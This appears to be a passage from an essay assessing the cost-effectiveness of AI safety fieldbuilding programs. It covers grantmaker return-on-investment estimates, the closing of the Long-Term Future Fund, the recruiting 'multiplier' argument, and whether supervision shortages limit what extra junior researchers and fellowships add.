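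The team estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, based on estimates for about 85% of the grants. At that rate, $13.1 million would produce about $72 billion. Coefficient Giving calls the numbers early and uncertain. If the team has overestimated the programs' effect on careers tenfold, the return is still $550 per dollar, so almost any program that changes a few careers will look worth funding under a model like this. The model is more useful for ranking programs, which requires similar data from each. The team found that applicants tracked their outcomes in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

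In Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger*, the same team also describes moving toward a view of impact that goes beyond direct return on investment. It now considers, for example, influence on major funders and new organizations that later raise large sums. These may well matter more than a few extra placements, but no cost-per-researcher figure includes them.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on personal judgment. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the fund aimed to use grantmakers who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research and policy work, because full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work to form deep opinions about it. The fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. A proper evaluation could cost a large share of a grant that size. Arb, for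 example, charged AI Safety Camp $10,000 for its assessment.

In 2026 the fund's managers decided to close it. The announcement gives several reasons: other funders now make similar grants, the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and unusual grants created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started, where evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much. The other $0.9 million or so goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

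The successor has a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, reasonably concludes in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its evaluation of the old fund doesn't apply to the new one. A serious drawback of deciding by judgment is that the old managers' sense of who was promising mostly leaves with them, although one of them plans to advise the new fund. If the old fund had published what became of the people it paid to learn AI safety research, the new team could have used the results.

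### The multiplier argument

Funders can accept such rough evidence partly because they believe recruiting can achieve far more than direct work. In Bergal's simple version of the argument, a person can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Recruiting the friend would nearly double what the person achieves over a career.

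She names two premises: how good the person's own direct work would have been, and how easily one can persuade people of similar talent. The argument needs at least three more:

a. The friend would not have entered the field anyway, or would have entered much later.

b. The field has money and supervision for one more person, so that the friend does not simply take somebody else's place.

c. The friend was not already doing something about as valuable.

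A rough calculation shows why the argument persuades people. At a 20% discount rate, ten years of research are worth about 4.5 years of research done today. A researcher who becomes an organizer therefore breaks even by adding one equally good researcher every four or five years, which is a very low bar. But if the recruits are on average a tenth as productive as the organizer would have been in research, the organizer has to add about two a year. If employers would also have filled four out of five of their jobs with someone as good, the organizer has to add 11 a year.

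Kairos's record is one way to judge whether this is realistic. Kairos started in mid-2024. By the time it reported its roughly 80 placements, it had 12 staff, most of them hired in 2026, so it had used perhaps ten staff-years. That is about eight placements per staff-year, which would meet the requirement of two a year if a quarter of them were net additions, but would fall short of 11 even if all of them were. The calculation ignores grants and the time of outside mentors.

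Bergal thinks that many of the latest hires at organizations such as Redwood, Apollo and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a top fieldbuilding organization and would have more impact there. She may be right about people with unusual talent for it. One grantmaker she quotes in support says that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless. The funding therefore probably sped up his career rather than adding a lifetime of work, as in the simple version. Another supporter would prefer that people keep doing direct work and spend more time helping with fieldbuilding.

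### Whether another junior researcher adds to the field

The premise about money and supervision is now the doubtful one for junior researchers. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programs in 2026, while the field had more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Some fellows attend two programs and others will return to a degree, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ the rest.

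In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they were short of senior people to supervise juniors, even where they had money to hire. As a result, they took only candidates who needed little supervision. Many expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, because experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners do. The interviews collected impressions rather than counts, but MATS trains junior researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for employers to take them on.

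Suppose an organization has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. A thirteenth junior would add nothing, however capable or well trained, because no one could supervise her. Hiring a fifth senior researcher would make room for three more juniors, adding four people's work in total. A program that turns experienced engineers or academics into research managers could therefore cost several times as much per participant as a student bootcamp and still be more cost-effective.

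Żurek reports similar shortages of experienced operations staff, fieldbuilders and grantmakers. Like 80,000 Hours, she says generalist openings attract many applicants but very few whom the employer would accept. She warns that she had been in the field for four months, and that much of her evidence comes from Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. A reader disputed the shortage of fieldbuilders, arguing that environmental, labor and health movements employ tens of thousands of professional organizers and that AI safety organizations may be searching too narrowly. If so, employers could reduce the shortage by accepting people who have yet to learn about AI safety.

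Employers have the records that would settle much of this. Besides asking hiring managers about the other finalists, an evaluator could find out how long each search took and whether the employer had to advertise again. The answers would give a rough idea of what another candidate adds:

| What happened | What an extra qualified candidate adds |
|---|---|
| The employer filled the job in weeks and would gladly have hired any of five finalists | Almost nothing, unless the job's loser would have left the field |
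| The runner-up was clearly weaker | The difference between the two |
| Earlier searches failed and the job stayed empty | Nearly all of the person's work |
| The employer created the job for the candidate | Nearly all of it, unless the money would have paid for someone else |

Vacancy records would give only some of the answer. AI safety organizations create jobs as they receive funding, and more good candidates may persuade a donor to fund more jobs. One check is to compare the number of filled research posts with the number of fellows finishing each year. If the number of fellows doubles and the number of posts barely changes, additional junior researchers are mostly taking posts that others would have filled.

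Programs can fairly reply that they save employers the work of screening. The employers MATS interviewed trusted a reference from someone they knew, who had worked directly with the candidate, far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship provides such a reference, which can be useful even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway, because employers with little time for supervision need to avoid hiring the wrong person.

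The saving has to be large to cover the cost of a fellowship, though. If MATS places 90 of 120 fellows and saves employers $20,000 per hire in searching and testing, the total saving is $1.8 million, while the cohort costs $6 million at $50,000 per fellow. Avoiding bad hires could add much more to the saving. One could ask hiring managers what they would have paid to find the same person with the same confidence.

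Some of the employers suggested getting this benefit more cheaply through a four-week work trial, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would sacrifice most of the research. Others wanted longer observation, because three months often doesn't reveal who can work independently. Either way, a program justified by its screening value should be compared with a work trial. The employer's saving also leaves out the loss to rejected applicants who were just as good.
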